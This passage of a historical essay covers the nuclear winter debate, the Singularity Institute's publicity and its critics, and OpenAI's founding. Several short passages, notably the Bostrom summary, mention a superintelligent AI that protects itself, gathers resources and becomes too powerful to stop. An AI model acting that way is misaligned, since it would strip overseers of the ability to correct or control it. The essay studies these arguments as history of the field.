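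The most damaging reply came from climate modellers who took the problem seriously. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, in which winds move smoke and oceans warm the land. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) concluded that the global apocalypse in the first papers had become very improbable. They thought the likely effects resembled a "nuclear autumn". According to Shortform, the milder calculations put the cooling at 10 to 20 degrees instead of about 35.

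A drop of that size in midsummer could still destroy a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider resisted the suggestion that they had refuted the basic idea. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by Turco, Toon and the rest of the original team, reached a similar estimate, with average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land in northern mid-latitudes. The first estimate was therefore too high by perhaps a factor of two or three, but later work still found cooling. Such revisions are fairly ordinary for a new calculation, but the first version of this one had already reached tens of millions of people.

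Some scientists were angrier than the numbers alone would explain. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, reports that George Rathjens, an arms-control expert at MIT, complained about the misrepresentation of science, and that the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained about a lack of scientific integrity. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan had thanked both Rathjens and Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who later called him a "propagandizer", for discussing the article or reading a draft.

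Teller was not a neutral judge, since he favoured a nuclear build-up and had helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory. Rathjens is harder to dismiss as a hawk. He objected to how the scientists had presented the work to the public, and improving the model could not have resolved his objection.

### The smoke over Kuwait

In January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, Sagan and others warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt agriculture across South Asia. Sagan compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer". The physicist Fred Singer, who debated him on American television, expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

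Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and firefighters capped the last one in November. The sky over the Gulf went dark at midday and temperatures fell by several degrees. But little smoke reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and Asian harvests did not fail. Singer's forecast had been much closer than Sagan's, and Sagan later listed his own among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

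Kuwait was a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. The wells burned separately in a desert, whereas a bombed city might produce a firestorm, in which many fires merge and send smoke high into the air in a single hot column. The Kuwait fires were some evidence against the idea that smoke starting at low altitude would rise into the stratosphere as the sun warmed it. But the public had heard a famous scientist predict a disaster that did not happen, and a failed prediction is the most obvious way for a warning to discredit its cause.

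Even so, the Kuwait fires came too late to explain much of the field's decline. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) counted the major publications by year and found that they had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987. In 1989 The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* described the theory as having faded from public view before a modest comeback. Badash mentions the fires only alongside budget cuts and the Reagan administration's success in using the theory for its own ends. Judging by the dates, I think the fires hurt Sagan more than they hurt the field.

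### Washington, Moscow and the freeze movement

The attention brought a lot of research in the first years. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after TTAPS, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. American funding came from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. A separate international project involved 300 scientists from more than 30 countries and published its results in 1985, as Thomas Malone, one of its defenders, noted in a letter to The Scientist.

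Officials also accepted that the effect might be real. Retro Report, a documentary producer, has news footage from December 1984 of a National Academy of Sciences panel backing the theory, and from March 1985 of the Pentagon accepting it as valid. But the administration drew the opposite conclusion to Sagan's. It argued that the arms build-up and planned missile defences it already favoured would prevent nuclear war, and therefore nuclear winter. Others proposed aiming at fewer cities or building smaller weapons.

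Reagan said in February 1985 that many reputable scientists were warning that nobody would win a nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev went further in a 2000 interview, saying that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His account deserves some weight because he made many of the decisions. But he was speaking long afterwards about a motive that reflected well on him, and he credited the models, some of which Soviet scientists had run themselves, rather than the publicity.

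There was less sign of influence at the time. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that Soviet sources drew only one policy lesson from nuclear winter, that the United States should accept Soviet arms-control proposals. He saw no public sign that Soviet strategy or civil defence had changed. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected either side's arms reductions.

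The nuclear freeze movement complicates any claim that the publicity succeeded. The movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, was already very large when *Parade* published Sagan's article. The peace movement also had a part in starting the research, because the journal *Ambio* planned the special issue that Crutzen and Birks wrote for amid that movement's revival. Three weeks after the *Parade* article, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, so the article's effect on opinion is nearly impossible to isolate.

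Powell finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time of the campaign. This is a reason not to assume that heavy press coverage makes people very afraid. It doesn't show that the campaign failed, since Sagan was mainly arguing that a war would be worse than people thought, and someone could believe him while also thinking war less likely.

### What climate models have found since 2007

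Research almost stopped between 1994 and 2006. Two papers in 2007 restarted it, using better climate models to simulate a smaller war in which India and Pakistan attack each other's cities with a total yield of little more than one megaton. A further study simulated the amount of smoke that a war between the United States and Russia might produce. The figures below come from Scouras and colleagues, except those in the first two rows.

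| Estimate | War | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | Up to about 35°C, over land |
| TTAPS authors, 1990 | Full US–Soviet exchange | 10–20°C, midsummer land average in northern mid-latitudes |
| 2007 revival, large war | 150 million tonnes of smoke | 7–8°C, global average |
| 2007 revival, regional war | India–Pakistan | 1.25°C, global average |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | India–Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |

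The last three rows are not directly comparable with the first two, because a global average includes the oceans, which cool slowly. A fall of 7 or 8°C in that average would be enormous. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, quotes the finding that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age.

Scientists at Los Alamos, one of America's nuclear-weapons laboratories, used the same India–Pakistan scenario and climate model as an earlier university study, which had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The two studies differed on how high the smoke would rise, which depended on how much fuel there was to burn and whether a firestorm would form. The university scientists replied that the fire Los Alamos modelled was not typical of a densely populated city. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, then found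 that the smoke would rise higher and have a larger effect than Los Alamos had found, though the effect would not last as long as in the university study.

Ross thinks the disagreement has divided scientists by institution since the 1980s, with university scientists finding severe effects and weapons scientists stressing uncertainty. The Livermore result fits this pattern only loosely. The two groups also rarely work together, which makes it harder to settle what is partly a technical question about how cities burn.

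The latest official assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered in 2021. The committee ran no models, but proposed four scenarios for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It noted that many older studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals would allow. It judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate relatively robust, but found that they know much less about the fires and the smoke they would produce. It recommended that research groups run the same cases through different models and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

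Studies largely support the central idea of nuclear winter, that the planet would cool substantially if enough soot reached the stratosphere. Four decades later, the main uncertainty is still how much soot a nuclear war would put there.

### Did the campaign create the field or cost it its funding?

The campaign probably did not create the field. Congress held hearings on the consequences of nuclear war in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published and more than a year before *Parade*. The government was already funding work on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war before the public heard about TTAPS. Some research programme would very likely have followed without the campaign.

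Without publicity, nuclear winter might have been a smaller subject and easier to ignore. Livermore scientists had studied the climatic effects of dust from nuclear explosions in the 1960s, but nobody promoted that work as important for nuclear policy. Publicity made it awkward for officials to let nuclear winter drop in the same way. It brought Sagan before Congress, and in 1985 Congress ordered the Pentagon to review the science.

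On the other side, Scouras and colleagues say that the early mixture of science and politics gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings. They still put the end of the Cold War first among the reasons for the field's decline, since a large nuclear war suddenly seemed improbable and interest in "all things nuclear" fell. A better test would compare funding for nuclear winter research with funding for other research on the effects of nuclear war over the same years. If both fell equally, the 1983 campaign would deserve little of the blame for the decline.

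The case that the campaign did lasting harm is strongest for the period after 2007. Governments of the nuclear powers showed little interest in the new findings, and the end of the Cold War no longer explained this well, because India, Pakistan and North Korea were building up their arsenals. A Swiss government task force, a Swedish physicians' group and Open Philanthropy funded the research instead. But the scientists who revived the research also called for nuclear disarmament, sometimes in the research papers themselves. Officials could have ignored them because they disliked that advice, even if they remembered nothing about the *Parade* article.

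## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013: criticism of a visible group with few papers

For most of its first twelve years, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was in public view but had published very few papers. Carl Sagan's team, by contrast, already had a paper on its way to print when it took nuclear winter to the newspapers. The institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since early 2013, warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. Some of its sharpest critics shared this worry, and two of them, in 2010 and 2012, advised donors to withhold donations, partly because they thought the institute might be making the danger worse.

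### Summits, blog posts and a small budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. On early tax forms, it described its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. He at first expected a superintelligent machine to be morally superior too, but by about 2003 he had concluded that it would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute then began to warn about superintelligence, though it still hoped to build a safe version.

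For several years the Singularity Institute (SIAI) put much of its effort into finding sympathisers. In 2006 it launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote the "Sequences", several hundred blog posts on how to think clearly, and in 2009 the institute founded the forum LessWrong, where readers of the posts gathered. Yudkowsky also wrote a popular Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry succeeds by reasoning well. In *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a user pointed out that the institute's website described the forum as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

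In *SIAI* (2011), another user reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. The reviewer had no connection with the institute at the start but decided by the end to donate to it. In 2007, Thiel and two others gave a total of $323,000. That year's Summit cost $101,577 and was free to attend. The institute started charging for entry in 2008, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. Recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online.

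Most of the remaining money paid for people. Notes of an interview by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) list four full-time employees who earned about $226,000 a year between them, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. A programme for visiting fellows, many of them students, cost about $15,000 a month, which brought the total for salaries and fellows to roughly $406,000 a year. Publicity used little of the institute's money by this point, because the Summit paid for itself and blog posts took only the writers' time, which they might otherwise have spent on papers.

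The institute produced some research, but not much. For 2009 it listed five papers, four of them for conferences on computing and philosophy, and five talks, four of them at its own Summit. A commenter in the 2011 discussion complained that a visitor looking for accomplishments would find "not a single article in a peer-reviewed journal", and that this compared badly with any other ten-year-old research institute.

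The same commenter thought that skipping journals had also helped the institute, because it did not have to read and cite a machine-ethics literature that was "mostly useless" and nearly a decade behind it. But its ideas were scattered over hundreds of web pages full of private jargon. Newcomers kept asking why nobody could simply tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and the institute had no short, well-referenced paper to give them, though such papers would have helped its publicity as well as its research.

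### "Existential Risk and Public Relations"

In August 2010 a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that talking about a danger can make people less willing to think about it. When people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the claim and, if they know the speaker campaigns on existential risk, half-consciously think less of that subject too. Other people then avoid the subject for fear of the association, even if they never heard the original claim. A true claim can do the same damage when the audience cannot check it.

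The main example multifoliaterose gave was a remark by Yudkowsky about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have to recognise another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Listeners could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky thought his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. In multifoliaterose's view, people react especially badly to such claims because they suspect a bid for status.

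In graduate school, multifoliaterose had met many able people whom he wanted to take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and multifoliaterose believed this had made them less interested in the subject. He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by making such claims, and that donating to the institute probably did more harm than good.

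multifoliaterose advised donors to withhold donations and tell the institute that they would give if it required its staff to take more care. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, thought it had done some damage but more good. multifoliaterose replied that a conditional offer would still be better than an unconditional gift. This part of his case is easier to accept, since it requires only that the institute could improve and that donors had some influence over it.

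The claim of net harm depends on numbers that nobody had. Suppose a speaker reaches 1,000 people, of whom 10 decide to work on the problem and 100 decide never to go near it. If one in 20 of those 100 would otherwise have joined, the cause gains 10 people and loses 5. If one in five would have joined, it gains 10 and loses 20. Whether the talk does net harm also depends on how promising the alienated people were and whether they would ever have heard the argument from someone they trusted more.

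### Candour, audiences and missing evidence

Many replies on LessWrong were about honesty. Vladimir_Nesov wrote that people cannot choose how confident they are, and that "changing the apparent level of confidence is equivalent to lying". Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was asking for donations, so somebody was bound to ask whether his work was the most valuable available. If he thought it was, an evasive answer might lose him more respect than a direct one. One admirer used to wince when interviewers asked Yudkowsky strange questions, but had come to enjoy his direct answers.

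multifoliaterose answered in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, which he posted that October. A speaker who explains the reasons before the conclusion sounds less certain than one who opens with the conclusion, yet both have stated the same beliefs. This seems right, and it meets the charge of lying. It doesn't help much when an interviewer asks for a yes or no, or when a reader finds one startling sentence quoted without the reasons.

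Other people said that the institute had several audiences, and that a statement cautious enough for a mathematics department might not persuade the few people who would give their careers to the problem. One person replied that a few exceptional allies were better than many lukewarm ones. Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, went further and thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be useful. multifoliaterose disagreed because he knew very intelligent people who were quick to dismiss odd ideas but might still have done good work.

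The evidence about who had turned away was very weak. multifoliaterose gave his impression of an unstated number of acquaintances, nearly all from one discipline. One commenter, by contrast, said that Yudkowsky's essays on rationality were the whole reason for their interest in AI risk. But LessWrong comments were a poor way to settle the question, since people Yudkowsky had repelled were unlikely to read them.

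The most useful testimony came from a newcomer who thought that multifoliaterose had, if anything, understated the problem. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had convinced this commenter that existential risks deserved much more attention. But the commenter kept seeing "various red flags" on the forum, above all in a recent row over a deleted post, after which Roko, a well-known contributor, left. The commenter had become reluctant to be associated with the people who warned about these risks, while still taking the risks more seriously than before. Damage to the institute's reputation therefore did not always spread to its subject, although multifoliaterose had assumed it would.

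Another commenter thought better manners would not solve the problem. Scientists who study epidemics must pass peer review and win government grants, so their claims have survived some criticism by the time the public hears them. The institute did not face these tests, and the commenter attributed its poor public relations to its distance from ordinary science. If that was right, the institute needed papers and outside critics more than it needed a press officer.

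### The critic's retraction

In *Reflections*, multifoliaterose listed eight mistakes of his own. He had started his series of posts during the 2010 Summit, when the institute's staff were too busy to answer, and some readers took this for an ambush. He had written while upset, made personal criticisms and given the institute little praise. He had also suggested that donors would do better to support charities delivering health care in poor countries, which led readers to believe he was campaigning against existential-risk charities in general.

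His most serious mistake was factual. He had not shown the posts to anyone at the institute before publishing them, and a long exchange with Shulman afterwards convinced him that he had had "crucial misconceptions". He had not known about some of the institute's valuable work, and he had misread some of its policies. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that it rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture". He still thought the concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed in 2010 and no longer applicable to MIRI.

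These admissions weaken his estimate of the harm more than his account of how it happens. His own experience slightly supports that account, since readers who disliked his tone stopped listening to an argument they might have accepted. He could repair the damage because his critics were few and willing to talk to him for weeks, but someone who dismisses an institute after a single quotation rarely listens to the explanation.

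### Karnofsky's assessment

In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, wrote in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and two years later he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong because he expected everyone who cared to see it there.

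He had three main objections to the institute's reasoning.

- A "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Suppose the institute wrote down a goal for an all-powerful machine, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument that it was safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.
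- The institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, yet the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would act on goals of its own.
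- The institute's scenario needed a sudden jump to superintelligence. If progress was more gradual, people would have better tools and more knowledge by the time the danger arrived, and theories worked out in 2012 would probably be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky's first two points led him to think that supporting the institute might raise the risk. He argued that the institute would encourage anyone it persuaded to build an agent and trust a theory to keep it safe, whereas ordinary software developers would have built a tool. He thought it far more likely, though, that the institute's work would have no effect. multifoliaterose, by contrast, feared that the institute would drive listeners away. Better public relations would have reduced that problem but worsened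 the one Karnofsky described, because more people might have followed the institute's advice.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation had more to do with publicity. Raising awareness was one of its main goals, and it had produced "enormous quantities of public argumentation", but he had never found a clear answer to his basic objections. It seemed to produce few publications per person, and its staff seemed to spend their time on blog posts and rationality training. Yudkowsky was planning books for a popular audience. Karnofsky doubted that any of this advanced the theory or reached the people most likely to build advanced AI.

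He also saw little evidence for the institute's belief that its members were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which would not show that their author could play. Few impressive people had endorsed the institute's specific arguments. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of its $541,080 budget, which suggested to him poor hiring or poor controls.

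Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, had made a careful version of this case in the comments on Karnofsky's 2010 post. He argued that voting can be worthwhile even though a single vote may have only a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, because so much depends on the result. Karnofsky replied that he objected to relying on probabilities nobody could estimate, because a vague story about vast stakes could then justify almost any donation. He had no objection to small probabilities themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He noted that the best-known people at the institute also rejected the tiny-chance argument, since they wanted support only from people who thought the institute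 was strong.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to set money aside in a fund for later. Like multifoliaterose, he thought withholding donations would give the institute a reason to improve. He did not think it should lose all its funding, and said he would try to raise more money for it if new arguments changed his mind.

### What the institute conceded and what it disputed

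Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the study of cryonics and nanotechnology, had become executive director the year before. He read a draft of Karnofsky's assessment and agreed that some of its complaints were correct, particularly those about past competence. He thought the rest were wrong but agreed that the institute had not yet answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour and put it at the top of the published assessment.

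Muehlhauser was even blunter in the discussion that followed. He said he had no management experience and had solved most of the institute's problems by reading expert advice and asking people who had solved them before. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. A sceptical reader inferred that if the institute had neglected standard advice on running a charity, it might also have neglected standard knowledge in AI.

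The institute had a better answer about the theft. The comments on *reply to holden on the singularity institute*, Muehlhauser's full response, include an account of the board meeting where members decided to report the loss, even though they expected donors to punish them for it. Many charities hide such thefts, so the institute may have looked worse than its peers because it was more honest. But it had no independent audit, and one reader's friend, an accounting student, said he would never give to a charity without one.

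Muehlhauser disagreed about tools, arguing that designing a safe tool of great power would need the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He added that agents would be so profitable and useful to armies that somebody would build one. Even if six careful teams stopped at tools, the seventh might not. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, had told Karnofsky much the same a year earlier. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of their discussions, Tallinn warned that a simple program could repeatedly question such a tool and act on the answers. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

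Companies now run driverless taxis and sell AI agents, so Tallinn and Muehlhauser were right about the temptation to build agents. That doesn't show that the institute's theory of Friendliness would have made agents safe, and Karnofsky's doubts about an untested theory do not depend on whether tools were more likely to be built than agents.

### The turn to mathematics

The institute had begun to change before Karnofsky published his assessment. Its August 2011 plan made "public-facing research" the first priority and outreach, education and fundraising the second. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although some would not appear until 2013. It also called 2012 the most successful year yet for fundraising, so the institute had evidently replaced any donors it lost because of the public criticism.

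In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced a much sharper break. The institute had a new name, would put less effort into public outreach and would concentrate on mathematics. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Summit, and the rationality training had moved to an independent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality.

MIRI gave two reasons for cutting back on outreach. It was not clear that more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do more of it, with a prestige that "MIRI cannot match". In giving the second reason, MIRI partly accepted the critics' point that an audience's response depends on who is speaking. It said that its earlier publicity had taken its mission to thousands of people and "grew our networks substantially", and did not call that publicity a mistake.

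The new research addressed problems a mathematician could work on without believing anything about superintelligence. One came from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that accepted only successors it could prove trustworthy might therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasoned as it did. Another came from Alfred Tarski's result that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Four people at a workshop in November 2012 found a partial way around this by using a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it.

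That comment helps to explain the change of plan. MIRI was still recruiting, but now by offering specialists problems to solve. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a meeting in October 2013, Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted exceptionally intelligent people more easily than writing about strategy did, and was better received in universities. He hoped that some of these people would then think about strategy as well, and believed that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design a safe system.

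Research and publicity overlapped in other ways. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) counted outreach to researchers as a research activity. MIRI's papers explaining earlier ideas had been useful mainly because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month. A count of publications therefore overstates how far the institute had moved from persuasion to research.

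| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Main public event | Annual Summit, 2006 to 2012 | None in 2013 |
| Direct outreach | Summit, videos, interviews, popular essays | New website, more social media, a few talks |
| Peer-reviewed publications | Fewer in all the years to 2011 than in 2012 alone | A record in 2012, with some delayed to 2013 |
| Typical research expense | Fellows' programme, about $15,000 a month | Mathematics workshops, about $5,000 each |

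MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes its direct outreach that year as sparse, and in 2014 MIRI planned to reduce it further. The table also shows that a workshop cost less than 1% of the 2009 budget, so lack of money alone can't explain why the institute had not held one earlier. Karnofsky recalled in 2012 that the institute's representatives had at first implied they had no use for more funding, though they later said otherwise. Tallinn also thought it had enough money for what it was doing in 2011. It seems to have lacked people who could do the research and a definite set of problems to give them.

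MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filings. That is about twelve times the 2009 budget, before adjusting for inflation. MIRI had returned to publicity by then, so the figure does not measure the cost of research.

More papers did not persuade every specialist that the research was useful. At the October 2013 meeting, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the right skills, or that designers had to build in safety from the start. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked how MIRI's approach would apply to systems that learn from data and that nobody fully understands. He doubted that building AI this way would necessarily make it dangerous. But these disagreements were about which research to do, and critics could now argue with particular results and designs. That had been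 hard when the institute's case was spread over a website and a forum.

### Whom the publicity brought in

The early publicity reached some of the people who later funded the research. One of them, Tallinn, told Karnofsky in 2011 that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He considered this by far its most important contribution, and said he knew little about its research. He also valued the Summit. But when Karnofsky asked whether the institute should work on awareness or on technical tools for safety, he answered that "clearly tools are more valuable than awareness".

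Some donors may not have accepted the argument. Karnofsky had heard Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and got the impression that both disagreed with the institute's main claims. He suspected they supported it because of the conference, or out of enthusiasm for ambitious technology in general. If so, the Summit brought in money that a careful paper about AI risk would not have attracted.

Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the singularity. He also said that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had become a supporter of the institute. Tallinn quoted Looks telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" These examples come from the institute and its friends, who had good reason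 to remember successes, but they show that its publicity reached at least one specialist of the kind multifoliaterose was afraid of losing. Looks's joke suggests that he had noticed Yudkowsky's manner and listened anyway.

Karnofsky, the institute's critic, may also have been its most important convert. In June 2010 he wrote that everything he knew about the subject came from LessWrong, from a related blog and from conversations with Vassar, and that he planned to attend that year's Summit. By 2012 he considered reducing existential risk a promising cause for philanthropy, though he advised against funding the institute. He later led Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant, the decision mainly reflected the judgements of three people, including Karnofsky. The online chronology lists grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million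 in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, was publishing peer-reviewed work on the same risks, and one of multifoliaterose's readers had told him to fund it if he wanted an academically respectable account. Its standing is some evidence that Yudkowsky's remarks had not ruined the subject's reputation, at least among people who could tell the two institutes apart. Its work also makes the Singularity Institute's contribution harder to measure, because Tallinn and Karnofsky might eventually have learned about AI risk from Oxford, though probably later, and perhaps only when Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014.

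## "Superintelligence" and the founding of OpenAI: warnings that drew people into building AI

The Singularity Institute's publicity reached future donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, but also people who went on to build AI. According to the acceleration argument, warnings about superintelligence helped create the companies now competing to develop it, and so may have brought the danger closer. There is unusually good evidence about the motives of the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because one of them, Elon Musk, sued the others and years of private emails came out in court.

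### DeepMind, Bostrom and Musk

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people in every area. Mainstream opinion considered this far-fetched. Two of the early investors, Peter Thiel and Tallinn, came from the Singularity Institute's circle. Tallinn's investment fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

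*Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, says that in 2010 Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing, finding it too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later that year. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could become too powerful to stop, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He also warned that teams racing to build such a machine first would be tempted to skimp on safety. In August 2014 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

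Early in 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By the end of the year, he and Musk had started OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build such intelligence.

### "Someone other than Google"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and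 researchers would be paid as they might be at a start-up if it worked.

A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been planning a public letter about regulation. Altman now suggested getting the laboratory under way before releasing the letter, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

That November, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief", according to Field's list of the trial exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The founders launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

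Their fear of DeepMind grew after the launch. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They did not want Musk to be able to create one either.

So the founders seem to have feared the wrong person controlling AI at least as much as they feared an AI that nobody could control. This helps explain their hurry, because the fear that a rival might use AI to rule the world is a much more direct reason to build it first. An uncontrollable AI would be just as deadly whoever built it, so fear of one is a reason to build first only for people who expect to be more careful than their rivals.

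Altman's first emails should be read with some caution, because he was asking Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, for money and public support. But they are better evidence than the founders' testimony at the 2026 trial, when both sides had a legal interest in their version of events. Musk testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he meant a 2015 conversation in which Page, Google's co-founder, accused him of favouring humans over digital life. Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jury unanimously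 decided Musk had sued too late, and that he vowed to appeal. The verdict did not settle which account was right.

### Ten million dollars for research

The attention also brought money for research. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept the media out and would not share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Legg joined the panel. Sutskever attended eleven months before he helped found OpenAI.

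An open letter followed, calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER, a Cambridge research centre, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind. Musk then committed $10 million, saying he agreed with the "leading AI researchers" who said AI safety was important. The Puerto Rico organisers had first talked to specialists in private, and the specialists' signatures then persuaded Musk, whereas Eric Drexler's publicity had alienated chemists before they could help him.

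Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre to study AI strategy and policy. Three projects dealt with how AI systems could learn what people want. Others were about how a system could explain its decisions, how it could act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee, and how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control. MIRI won a grant for work on the goals of superintelligent systems.

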